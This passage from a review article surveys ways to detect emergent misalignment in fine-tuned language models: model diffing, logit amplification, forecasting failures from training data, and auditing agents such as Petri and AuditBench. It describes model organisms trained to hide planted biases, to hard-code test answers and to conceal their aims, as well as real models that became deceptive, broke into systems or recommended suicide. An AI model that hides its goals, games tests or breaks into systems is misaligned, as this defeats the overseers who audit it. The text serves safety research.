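The toxic persona feature can also rise before tests detect any misbehaviour. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples in different proportions, in sets of 6,000. When only 5% were bad, the feature was substantially more active but the misalignment score was still 0%. The score rose above zero only when bad examples made up 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code. The feature also responded to a somewhat different failure from the one that led researchers to choose it. It was more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model also scored 0% on the misalignment questions, though other tests found that it had become more deceptive.

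An exploratory experiment with two small Llama models found a similar gap without using an SAE. The experimenter trained the models on mixtures of good and bad medical advice, then measured how far their activations had turned away from those of a model trained only on good advice. With 5% bad advice, the activations turned 28% as far as they did with 100%. AI judges that read the models' answers to open-ended questions detected little until all the advice was bad. An AI agent then improved the questions over many rounds, but even its best set revealed the problem only when at least half the advice was bad.

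This measure would be hard to use in practice. It shows that the activations have changed but not what the change means, and two batches of good advice would also produce somewhat different activations. It also requires a twin model trained on clean data, and a developer who doesn't suspect the data is unlikely to have one.

### One direction for different kinds of bad data

If many kinds of bad training data had the same internal effect, a single monitor could give early warning of misalignment, even from causes nobody had thought of. Soligo, Turner and colleagues found evidence for such a shared effect in 2025. They fine-tuned models on different harmful datasets, and for each they calculated a direction of misalignment by subtracting the average activation during good answers from the average during misaligned ones. They compared these directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical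 directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Most of the similarities were above 0.8, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026).

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) also reports agreement between separately trained misaligned models, with a similarity of 0.90 compared with 0.11 expected by chance. Nadaf found a small set of related directions in a model before any harmful fine-tuning, by having it read the same answers as the words of a reckless speaker and then of a cautious one. Removing those directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but the model also failed to learn the bad advice. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned a small model separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice. They then ranked 368 attention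 heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, by their contribution to misalignment. Three heads were among the top five in all three cases.

All of these models had learned from bad advice, and Li and colleagues found that the agreement did not extend to models trained on insecure code. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, an open model, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had an average similarity of 0.77, but those for medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical direction from the medical model reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction increased them to 15.3%. A monitor built from examples of bad advice might therefore have missed the insecure code that led to the discovery of emergent misalignment. The toxic persona feature did respond to insecure code in GPT-4o,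 so whether the agreement extends to code may depend on the model and the method. *An Emergent Mirage* also found only limited evidence for stable internal signs of emergent misalignment.

### Exaggerating the difference

Some new behaviours are so rare that testers would need thousands of answers to see one. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, from a company that specialises in interpretability, describes a way to make them more common. A model calculates its probabilities for the next token from scores called logits, one for each possible token. Researchers take the scores from the model before and after training and compute

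*s*<sub>amplified</sub> = *s*<sub>after</sub> + α(*s*<sub>after</sub> − *s*<sub>before</sub>)

where α is a positive number that sets the size of the exaggeration. They choose a token using the amplified scores, add it to the text and repeat.

Suppose only two tokens are possible, one beginning a harmless answer and the other a harmful one. Training leaves the harmless token's score at 5 and raises the harmful token's from −5 to −3. The chance of a harmful answer is 1/(1 + e<sup>g</sup>), where *g* is the gap between the scores, so training raises it from about 1 in 22,000 to 1 in 3,000. Setting α = 3 adds three times the change from training, which brings the harmful token's score to −3 + 3 × 2 = 3. The gap shrinks to 2, and the chance of a harmful answer rises to about 1 in 8.

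Goodfire tried the method on a small Llama model that it had fine-tuned on medical advice, 5% of it bad. In one test prompt, a user said she had had enough of her husband and asked what to do. About 1 in 10,000 answers was harmful without amplification, compared with 1 in 30 with amplification at α = 0.3. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer, a tester would have needed about 30,000 samples without amplification and about 90 with it.

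Amplification can also give a warning during training. After the first 5% of one stage of training, another small model refused a mildly nasty request in all 50,000 attempts, but its amplified version complied once in 25. The finished model complied once in 100 attempts without amplification, so a developer who had tested the amplified version at the 5% mark could have stopped the run then.

The amplified rates do not show how common a behaviour is without amplification, and setting α too high produces nonsense. Someone also has to supply the prompts and recognise the problem. Goodfire's medical-advice test used prompts already known to bring out emergent misalignment, and an AI judge looked for harm in the answers.

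*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for special prompts. The method runs both models on ordinary web text and lists the tokens whose scores most often rise sharply after training. A model fine-tuned on false facts about baking cakes gives higher scores to words like "cake" even in unrelated texts. In a model with many deliberately planted biases, a single pass found tokens related to about a third of them. The method would probably be good at catching a verbal habit like OpenAI's goblins, but it may miss a tendency to deceive, which has no such obvious vocabulary.

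### Comparing what the models write

Outsiders usually cannot read a commercial model's activations, but they can compare its answers with those of other models. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, fed the answers to a separate "reader" model whose SAE has 65,536 features. They counted how many answers from each model activated each feature and looked for the largest differences. Grok-4, for example, clarified ambiguous questions more often than nine other leading models. Successive OpenAI models acknowledged trade-offs increasingly often.

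The SAE's advantage over a language model that reads the answers is uncertain. Using the SAE, Jiang and colleagues found larger differences than their language-model baselines did, with between an eighth and a half as many tokens. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports that an improved baseline did about as well as the SAE and tended to find more abstract differences. Jiang and colleagues' feature list also had a gap that matters for safety work. About 4,000 features had no label, perhaps because the SAE's supplier had removed many harmful ones.

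Another approach is to work out what training rewarded. The scoring system in reinforcement learning is often a second model, called a reward model, and nobody may know exactly what earns a high score. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) presents a system called Obj-Disco that approximates the score as a combination of objectives written in English. It uses copies of the model being trained, saved at several points during training. An AI model compares their answers to the same prompts and proposes objectives that might explain how the answers changed over time. Obj-Disco keeps the proposal that best accounts for the rewards, finds the answers whose rewards are still hardest to explain, and prompts the AI model for new proposals based on those answers.

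Chen and colleagues tested Obj-Disco on a reward model meant to make an assistant more helpful. In one trial, it found that the training had encouraged specific advice and long answers, but also greater permissiveness about illegal or unethical acts. They repeated the search 34 times with each of six methods, and an AI judge decided whether any of the objectives found was misaligned.

| Method | Trials that found a misaligned objective |
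|---|---|
| Obj-Disco | 20 of 34 (58.8%) |
| Choosing from 15 objectives written by people | 15 of 34 (44.1%) |
| Choosing from 3 objectives written by people | 8 of 34 (23.5%) |
| Proposing many objectives, then filtering them | 7 of 34 (20.6%) |
| Asking an AI model once, with few examples | 2 of 34 (5.9%) |
| Asking an AI model once | 0 of 34 |

Obj-Disco clearly beat the other methods that had no prepared list. Its lead over the list of 15 objectives was small and could be due to chance, so the experiment does not show that open-ended discovery beats a good list made by people. A single run missed the problem about 40% of the time. If runs are independent, at least one of three would find it about 93% of the time.

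The system accepts an objective only if the model's score on it follows a smooth trend during training, so it could reject a behaviour that appears suddenly. It also explains only behaviour that the reward model rewarded. It could therefore miss side effects, such as praise for Nazis after training on code, in conversations unlike the training prompts.

### Shared flaws and harmless differences

A comparison cannot reveal a flaw that both models have to the same degree. Several Claude models broke into outside systems during tests, so comparing one with the next might have shown little change in recklessness. Developers can instead compare the finished model with the pretrained one, but then the differences include everything the model learned about being an assistant.

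Most items on such a list are harmless. Anthropic's crosscoder flagged thousands of features, and the company expects only a small fraction to matter. Suppose 10 of 5,000 features are dangerous, and a reviewer recognises nine of them but also suspects 2% of the harmless ones. The reviewer would then have to investigate about 100 false alarms along with the nine real problems. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* argues that earlier comparison methods fail to isolate the unusual differences that auditors want. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, adds that it is hard to show that fine-tuning caused a difference in features.

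Experiments tend to make the search look easier than it is, because researchers usually fine-tune a model on one narrow subject. Kocher and colleagues found that an earlier method, which compares average activations, got worse as they mixed more unrelated text into the training data. Their own method was less affected, but even their hardest mixture had only two parts ordinary text to one part special subject, whereas a commercial model's training covers thousands of subjects.

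Wang and colleagues found a failure they had not known about. OpenAI had trained a version of GPT-4o for internal use that would answer every request, and this model sometimes recommended suicide to users who had not mentioned it. The researchers noticed this in the model's answers to their open-ended questions, without using the SAE.

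## Forecasting failures from training data

Comparing two versions of a model can reveal a failure only after training has produced it. A forecast from the training data could come earlier, while the developer can still change the data cheaply. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, give another reason to act early, which is that safety training after a failure appears may teach a model to hide the failure. (They are not the Chen and colleagues who developed Obj-Disco.)

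### A question with a right answer

Each forecasting question in the benchmark combines a model, a dataset and a failure mode, such as sycophancy, deception or sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). The forecaster receives a definition of the failure mode, examples from the dataset and a description of the model, including how often it already shows the failure. The forecaster then estimates the probability that fine-tuning the model on the dataset will make the failure significantly more common. The benchmark has more than 5,000 questions, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes.

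To find out which failures emerged, the team gave the models 200 multiple-choice questions on each failure mode before and after fine-tuning. Exactly one option in each question is misaligned. In a question about sycophancy, for instance, a user wants to put all their savings into high-risk investments, and the misaligned option praises the idea. A failure counts as having emerged if the model chooses misaligned options significantly more often after fine-tuning, and if the increase is larger than the same model shows after fine-tuning on harmless subjects such as geography and music theory. The second condition is necessary because almost any fine-tuning shifts a model's answers a little.

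Ten of the datasets contained 1,000 examples of one failure in one field, such as financial answers that predict prices with false confidence. The team kept only examples that an AI safety monitor would not flag. Six more datasets were harmless, and the other 16 came from two public collections of ordinary training data, most with 10%, 25% or 50% bad examples mixed in. For the final test, the team set aside the five most capable models and nine of the datasets. This gave 426 questions, and the failure emerged in 95 of them, or 22%.

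Chen and colleagues scored the forecasts in several ways. The Brier score is the average of

(*p* − *y*)²

where *p* is the forecast and *y* is 1 if the failure emerged and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 22% would have scored about 0.17. The AUROC is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a random case in which the failure emerged than to a random case in which it did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

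### A forecast from four numbers

Leading AI models forecast poorly when the team asked them directly for a probability. Models that forecast their own behaviour did slightly worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.448, though they were less capable than the other forecasters. The team therefore broke the forecast into four numbers that are available before training.

The base rate, α, is how often the failure mode emerged when the team fine-tuned other models on other data. To measure the coherence, γ, an AI agent samples 100 to 200 examples from the dataset, searches the rest and writes a short report on anything that might corrupt a model. A second model uses the report to rate how coherently the data push towards the failure mode. The spillover, *B*, is the dataset's highest coherence rating for any of the 16 failure modes. The team included it because research on emergent misalignment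 had shown that one kind of bad data can cause many kinds of bad behaviour. The last number, *b*, is how often the model chose misaligned options before fine-tuning.

A simple formula, fitted to the results from the weaker models, combines the four:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = −1.97 + 0.96α + 2.40*B* − 0.50γ − 0.19*b*

Each number in the formula is measured in standard deviations from its average. If all four are average, the forecast is 12%. It rises to 48% if the dataset is one standard deviation above average in both *B* and γ, and to 71% if the failure mode is also one standard deviation more common than average. *B* comes from the same ratings as γ and nearly duplicates it, and the forecasts are just as good without γ, so the minus sign before γ does not mean that coherent bad data are safer.

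| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 17 leading AI models, asked directly | 0.48–0.65 |
| An open model fine-tuned to forecast | 0.68 |
| The base rate alone | 0.71 |
| Leading models shown how weaker models turned out after training on the same data | 0.72–0.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the four numbers | 0.79 |
| The formula | 0.80 |

The formula's Brier score was 0.134, compared with 0.206 for GPT-5.6 Sol given the same four numbers, so the formula's probabilities were much more accurate. On a version of the test in which half the failures emerged, the formula was right 69.7% of the time. If it is equally accurate for both outcomes, then in 100 ordinary cases it would catch about 15 of the 22 failures that emerge and raise about 24 false alarms. This is good enough to choose which datasets to examine more closely, but a developer who relied on it to approve datasets would miss almost a third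 of the failures.

The overall AUROC mixes two abilities, ranking failure modes and ranking datasets. The base rate alone reaches 0.71 because some failures are more common than others, but for any one failure mode it cannot distinguish a dangerous dataset from a safe one. The full formula has an AUROC of 0.79 on that narrower task, so reading the data clearly helps. The formula distinguishes much less between models, since only *b* depends on the model and it adds little. Chen and colleagues describe their forecaster as mostly an estimate of how hazardous a dataset is. The forecaster would have had little basis for predicting that insecure code would affect GPT-4.1 more than GPT-4o.

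### Finding the harmful examples

The same ratings can help decide which examples to delete. The team mixed 500 harmless examples with 250 of sycophantic business advice and 250 of sandbagging in programming, and asked an AI classifier to remove the bad ones. The classifier caught only 2% of the sandbagging examples on its own, and 21% when given the forecaster's ratings and reasoning. More neutral instructions raised the share to 9% without any forecast, so most of the gain came from the forecaster. Sandbagging is probably hard to catch because a single shallow answer looks like an ordinary weak one, and the pattern is visible only across many examples.

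The team then tried the method on 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public collection of AI-generated dialogues for training chat models. The method deleted 244 of them, although all 1,000 had passed OpenAI's filter for fine-tuning data. In the multiple-choice tests, fine-tuning on the rest added less misalignment than fine-tuning on the full set for all four models. But the reductions were tiny for three of the four, and for GPT-4.1, deleting 244 conversations at random reduced misalignment more. When an AI auditor held long conversations with versions of GPT-4.1, the one fine-tuned on the filtered data did not behave measurably better than the one fine-tuned on the full set.

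These conversations may have contained little to remove. When the team replaced a tenth of the data with sycophantic advice, filtering reduced the added misalignment by 26% in one open model and 59% in another. The team has therefore shown that the method can clean data with a substantial known flaw, but not that it makes ordinary training data safer.

### What the untrained model's activations add

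Chen and colleagues' forecaster needs no access to a model's internals, so it works for commercial models. But it also knows little about how a particular model will absorb the data. Li and colleagues looked for this information in the model's activations before fine-tuning. They ran the untrained model on the prompts in a harmful dataset and averaged its activations at the last token of each prompt to get a centre, **μ**. For a new prompt with activation **h**, they calculated the distance

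1 − cos(**h**, **μ**)

where cos is the cosine similarity. They predicted that the fine-tuned model would give its most harmful answers to the prompts closest to the centre.

The test used 822 prompts from real users in 12 combinations of a model and a dataset. An AI judge scored the harmfulness of each answer from the fine-tuned models. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that the closest prompts always produced the most harmful answers. In the same models before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07, so the pattern came from the training.

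The correlation of −0.73 makes individual prompts look more predictable than they are, because it is based on averages of up to 20 prompts with similar distances, and averaging removes most of the random variation. If that variation is independent between prompts, a correlation of −0.73 between averages of 20 corresponds to only about −0.2 between single prompts. Li and colleagues also reported the best-performing layer for each combination, which somewhat favours the method, though they found the pattern at many layers.

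The distance also cannot show whether a dataset is harmful. An activation at the end of a prompt does not depend on the answer that follows, so datasets of good and bad medical advice would have the same centre if they answered the same questions. The distance indicates where the effects will be strongest, but a developer has to know already that the answers are bad.

The method can also fail when a prompt changes slightly. Li and colleagues added a few random tokens to the end of eight standard questions. This barely changed the meaning, but the average harmfulness of the answers typically varied by more than 50 points out of 100 between versions of the same question. Distance was almost useless for predicting these changes. A direction fitted to the fine-tuned model's own scores did much better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75, but fitting it requires training the model first.

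The format of the training data also matters. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code, or insecure code as advice, the rate of misaligned answers fell by about half on average. A forecast based only on the data's content would miss this effect.

### What an R² of 0.4 is worth

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also used activations from before fine-tuning to try to predict how harmless the fine-tuned model's answer to each question would be, on a scale from 0 to 100. They measured how strongly the activations for each question pointed along 150 random directions. They then fitted a formula for predicting scores from these measurements, using the fine-tuned model's scores on some of the questions, and applied it to the rest.

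R² measures how accurate the forecasts are, and works like the fraction of variance explained for natural language autoencoders. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the mean, and 1 is perfect. On questions not used to fit the formula, R² ranged from 0.22 to 0.52, depending on the dataset, the questions and the activations used. In one case, a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice answered 1,414 ordinary questions. The forecast had a typical error of 20.2 points, compared with 26.5 for always guessing the mean, which gives an R² of about 0.4.

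With an error of 20 points, the forecast is too imprecise to support a decision about a single question. If errors follow a bell curve, a forecast of 60 means roughly a two-in-three chance that the true score is between 40 and 80, a range that includes both mostly harmless and seriously harmful behaviour. But the forecast could help a developer decide what to test first. Under the same assumption, the 141 questions with the worst forecasts would include about 58 of the 141 that turn out worst, compared with 14 in a random selection. Testing only those questions would still miss more than half of the worst ones.

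An R² of 0.4 shows that activations before fine-tuning contain some information about its effects, but it would not help a developer decide before training whether to use the dataset. It measures how well the formula explains differences between questions within one model, and the formula can be fitted only after training that model and testing it on other questions.

Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on answers from a chemistry forum, using the lowest-voted answers in one dataset and the highest-voted answers to the same questions in another. Both datasets made the models broadly misaligned, although the lowest-voted answers had a stronger effect. Few people who read the highest-voted answers would have expected them to cause misalignment, which is a reason not to rely on spotting harmful data.

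### How training on one value affects others

Training that developers intend to be beneficial can also have side effects. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that training a model to be more empathetic can make it more likely to promote conspiracy theories. They tried to predict such effects for 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave.

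The team trained four models on one value at a time, using two training methods, and tested them on scenarios in which two values recommended different actions. Suppose a model supports honesty in a share *a* of the relevant scenarios before training on empathy and *a*′ afterwards. The effect is

(*a*′ − *a*) / (1 − *a*) if support rises, and (*a*′ − *a*) / *a* if it falls.

If support rises from 60% to 80%, the effect is 0.5, because training has closed half the gap to 100%. If support instead falls to 30%, the effect is −0.5.

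To predict these effects, the team represented each value by its persona vector, which is the difference between the untrained model's average activations on answers that support the value and on answers that oppose it. The more similar the vectors for two values, the more training on one should strengthen the other. Across 49 trained values, this prediction had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the real effects, compared with 0.05 for a prediction based on the similarity of the values' written descriptions. No similarity measure could have scored above about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on empathy may affect honesty more than training on honesty affects empathy.

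This is better evidence that untrained activations can improve a forecast, because the team did not fit the prediction to the effects it was trying to predict. The gap between 0.45 and 0.05 also suggests that people who compare values by their names or definitions will often be wrong about side effects. But a correlation of 0.45 leaves most of the variation unexplained, so many individual predictions will be wrong.

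### From one subject to another

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a much tighter relationship, but it begins with a measurement of the trained model. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers about one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often the same behaviour appeared in others, such as do-it-yourself repairs. If *p* is the rate in the training subject and *q* the rate in another, the results lie close to the line

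Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*q*) = α + βΦ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*)

Here Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The intercept α and slope β differ for each pair of subjects. If α is −0.5 and β is 0.6, a model that gives unsafe medical answers 84% of the time would give unsafe repair advice about 54% of the time, and a model that does so 50% of the time in medicine would do so about 31% of the time in repair.

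The team fitted each line to four of the models and used it to predict the fifth. The median R² was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy. Sycophancy was easier to predict because its rate in a new subject was close to its rate in the training subject. Changing the learning rate or the length of training moved models along the same line, so a developer could reduce the spread of unsafe advice mainly by making the model learn less of it. But restricting training to the last three layers changed the line, and the behaviour spread less for the same amount learned.

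A developer who has tested a new model on medicine could use the line relating medicine to repairs to estimate the model's behaviour on repairs without testing it there. But somebody must already have thought of testing repairs and done so in other models. The estimate also depends on the grading instructions. Mukherjee and colleagues graded the same answers twice, classing 25.4% as unsafe with their own instructions but 4.3% with those from the original research on emergent misalignment.

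### How much and what

A forecast can state how common a known behaviour will be or name a behaviour that nobody has considered. The table groups forecasts by how unforeseen a failure they could reveal. A first-degree failure is a new instance of a known kind, a second-degree failure is a known kind with an unexpected cause, and a third-degree failure is a kind for which no concept exists.

| Forecast by | What someone must already have | What it predicts | Degree |
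|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | The dataset and a named failure | Whether the failure will become more common | Second |
| Li and colleagues | A dataset known to be harmful | Which prompts will produce the worst answers | First |
| Zhang and colleagues | The fine-tuned model's scores on other questions | Its score on a new question | First |
| Liu and colleagues | Two named values and examples of each | How training on one will affect the other | Second |
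| Mukherjee and colleagues | The fine-tuned model's rate in one subject and a fitted line | Its rate in another named subject | First |

All five predict magnitude, and none reaches the third degree. The methods of Chen et al. and Liu et al. come closest to anticipating an unknown unknown because they could connect a familiar failure with training data that nobody suspected.

Hindsight also makes these forecasts look better than they would have been before the discovery of emergent misalignment. Li and colleagues, who argue that the effect is predictable and not mysterious, predicted which prompts would be worst in models they already knew to be misaligned. The experts surveyed before the discovery became public had to predict what would happen without that knowledge. Similarly, Chen and colleagues calculated their spillover number because other researchers had already found by accident that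 narrow bad data can have broad effects.

Spillover might still be useful as a vaguer warning that something will go wrong, since it had a correlation of 0.79 with the number of failure modes a dataset caused. Chen and colleagues suggest leaving some failure modes out of the forecaster's training and checking whether it still flags the datasets that cause them. Such a warning about insecure code would have given a developer reason to ask the model a wide range of ordinary questions. But spillover is the highest of 16 ratings for named failures, so it may be low for a dataset whose only bad effect resembles none of them.

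In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tried something similar after training. They taught fine-tuned models to report unintended changes in their own safety, and the reports remained informative for categories of harm left out of that teaching. But every category came from the researchers' own list of 13.

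A forecast of a new kind of failure would have to describe the behaviour, when it will appear and how often, and give a testable reason. For emergent misalignment, it might have read: "After training on this insecure code, GPT-4o will give malicious answers to at least one in 20 ordinary questions, and some will praise Nazis. It will not do this if the users in the training examples ask for the security holes." Testers would know from the description what to look for, and from the rate how many answers to collect. Testing the second sentence would help show whether the forecaster had understood the cause or only been lucky. The forecaster would also have to keep the list of predictions short, since a list of thousands of possible failures will contain some true ones by chance.

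A forecast of a behaviour that has no name would need to contain examples of it, such as conversations the future model is likely to produce. People could compare these with the model's real conversations without naming what they share. One way to produce such examples is to train a smaller model on the same data. Results from weaker models improved forecasts of named failures in Chen and colleagues' benchmark. But a small model may not show the behaviour at all, as GPT-3.5 Turbo's weaker response to training on insecure code suggests.

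## AI agents that investigate other models

An auditing agent is an AI agent that questions and inspects a target model to find out what is wrong with it. Because it can follow up on anything odd, it could in principle find a failure that nobody had named in advance, whereas forecasting a failure from training data requires naming it first.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an early agent that investigates other models. The agent starts with a hypothesis about the target model, often a vague one, and writes prompts meant to elicit the behaviour. It reads the answers, and sometimes the target's active features, then keeps, changes or drops the hypothesis, and finally writes a report. In one investigation, the features suggested that the target recommended bottled water too often, and the agent saw this behaviour when it questioned the target.

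Researchers can also use agents to test interpretability tools. They can start the same agent afresh hundreds of times, with and without a tool, and compare the results, whereas a person who has solved a puzzle can't attempt it again without knowing the answer.

### With and without a list of concerns

Anthropic released *Petri*, an open-source auditing tool, in 2025. Researchers write "seed instructions" describing a scenario or behaviour they want to test. For each seed, an auditor agent makes a plan, talks to the target model and simulates any tools the target needs. A judge model then scores the transcript. Anthropic first ran Petri on 14 leading models with 111 seeds and found deception, cooperation with misuse and attempts to undermine oversight. The current version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, includes more than 170 seeds. Anthropic says a related tool, Bloom, examines chosen behaviours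 in more depth.

The seeds largely determine where Petri's auditor looks, although it invents the details of each conversation and may run into something unexpected. What it finds may also depend on the other materials it is given, since *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that context can affect the behaviour an automated auditor elicits.

*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) tries to test models without a predefined list of what to look for. Its aim is to find "unknown unknowns", defined as things that benchmark creators do not think to include. One model, the scientist, receives a random sample of earlier tasks and writes a new one as a computer program, with instructions and a way to score the answer. The scientist then compares the new task with the most similar earlier ones and discards it unless it is "interestingly new".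 Another model, the subject, attempts the task several times, and the result is added to the archive from which the scientist's later samples are drawn.

GPT-4o served as both scientist and subject, and 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks for about 10 cents each. One task was to start with 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4. GPT-4o answered 10 instead of 12. People judged 92% of the tasks they reviewed clear and valid. They mostly agreed with the automatic scores, though less often on very difficult tasks.

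The method found failures that its creators had not listed, but these were mainly failures of ability, where an answer is right or wrong. The scientist model might have generated a question about dinner guests for the model trained on insecure code, but this would have revealed a problem only if the judge had scored an invitation to leading Nazis as a failure rather than a valid answer. The scientist model also assesses which tasks are interesting, so its blind spots affect which ones enter the archive.

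*Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) found that AI judges were worse at detecting manipulation when they did not know which kind to look for. It tested them on ten kinds, such as hidden advertising and false claims of consensus. The test was designed to be easy, with obvious manipulation and each example kept to a single answer, but the gap persisted even among more capable judges.

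Another of Anthropic's agents holds hundreds of conversations at once without being given a specific behaviour to look for. It found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had planted in test models. Anthropic also credits it with surfacing the "spiritual bliss" state of Claude 4 models, in which conversations between two copies drift towards mystical expressions of gratitude and unity. Nobody had planted that behaviour, so it is a better example of open-ended discovery than the seven. But the agent produces many transcripts that may be concerning, and a person has to review them.

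### The auditing game

Most evidence about auditing agents comes from model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a hidden flaw. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the best-known example in 2025 as part of an auditing game, in which one team trains a flawed model and others try to find the flaw.

The team first trained the model on documents about an invented Oxford study. According to this study, all reward models share 52 biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. The team then taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so. The odd behaviours all came from the model doing whatever it believed its grader would reward. Because the team left out the other five biases, they could check whether the model had learned this general aim or only 47 habits.

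*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three of four human teams discovered the hidden aim. Anthropic's first investigator agent did so in 13% of attempts, and it often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and had another process combine their findings, the rate rose to 42%.

These early successes depended on access to the training data, through either a search tool or an SAE trained on the same data as the target. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that agents failed when the SAE had not been trained on documents about the invented study. The SAE may therefore have been mainly an elaborate way to search for incriminating documents. A developer investigating an accidental failure may not have such documents.

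For a 2026 rerun of the game, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an SAE and an NLA on generic text. They gave these tools to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it had no knowledge of the original game. The agent had to find as many of the target model's odd behaviours as it could, along with their root cause. It won only if its report showed that the target had knowledge of its graders' biases as a documented phenomenon.

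Anthropic reports that agents with NLAs won 12 to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Without NLAs, they won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and used the NLA to explain the target's activations. Some explanations described the chocolate as an instance of known reward-model biases. SAEs did not reliably help. They revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the biases in general.

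NLAs did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the agents found. They mainly helped an agent connect behaviours it had already noticed to a common cause, much as they had helped to explain Claude's replies in Russian. An agent still had to find a behaviour before NLAs could help explain it, for example by asking for a recipe and seeing the model add chocolate.

The success rate also depended on the researchers already knowing the answer. They trained the NLA at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. When they used a later layer, the explanations often mentioned individual biases but not reward models. Someone investigating an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. Even with the better layer, the agents failed in at least 85% of attempts.

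The agents' assumptions could also mislead them. Agents that could search only the pretraining data did better than agents that could search all the training data. The agents with full access assumed that the problem came from fine-tuning and searched mainly the fine-tuning data, but the documents about the invented study were in the pretraining data.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

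Testing a tool on a single model cannot show whether it works in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues created AuditBench, a set of 56 versions of Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version quietly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy, another becomes steadily more peppy during a conversation, and another gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback.

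The team planted each behaviour in four ways. They trained half the models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the rest on 40,000 invented documents describing it. They then trained all the models not to reveal the behaviour, either by having them imitate answers that didn't disclose it or with a stronger method that also penalised answers that did.

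An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It was told to look for a planted behaviour and could submit ten guesses, succeeding if any was right. Several tools used a helper model to write and run varied prompts.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the target continue raw text, with a helper | 58.0% |
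| Having the target write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the target's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports of conversations from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools do not read activations. Asking the target to write the user's next message worked well because the target then imitated the users in its training data. The model that flattered Anthropic researchers wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the agent the idea of comparing how the model treated people from different companies. With this tool and its helper, the agent found the behaviour in 29 of 32 attempts on the versions with the weaker training against confessing. None of the tools for reading or steering activations helped the agent find this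 behaviour.

Those tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% among models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. They made almost no difference among similar models that had learned from conversations, and after the stronger training they made the agent slightly worse. SAEs gave little benefit overall, but on one model they raised the number of successes from one to eight out of 16 by showing features about AI regulation and criticism of government, which prompted the agent to ask the right questions. Other tools did even better on that model.

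The agents knew there was something to find, but they often failed to guess what it was even when they had good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. The SAE showed a feature for the input and output format of programming competitions, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that agents can easily check a hypothesis but struggle to come up with the right one.

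A list of concerns could make this worse. Petri's standard seeds are mostly about dramatic opportunities for sabotage. Agents that read its reports questioned the target only about a third as often as agents without them, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the reports, such as self-preservation. They noticed that a model agreed with users' mistakes in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 without the reports. But they noticed another model's strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 attempts, compared with 60 without the reports.

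An agent may not need a hypothesis about a hidden behaviour to expose it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes fine-tuning a limited number of a model's parameters on a small, fixed set of examples. In controlled tests, this exposed hidden behaviours without anyone knowing what triggered them, and the examples did not have to closely resemble the behaviours. Someone still has to recognise a behaviour when it appears, and researchers have yet to compare the method with other auditing tools.

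### When a model will not explain itself

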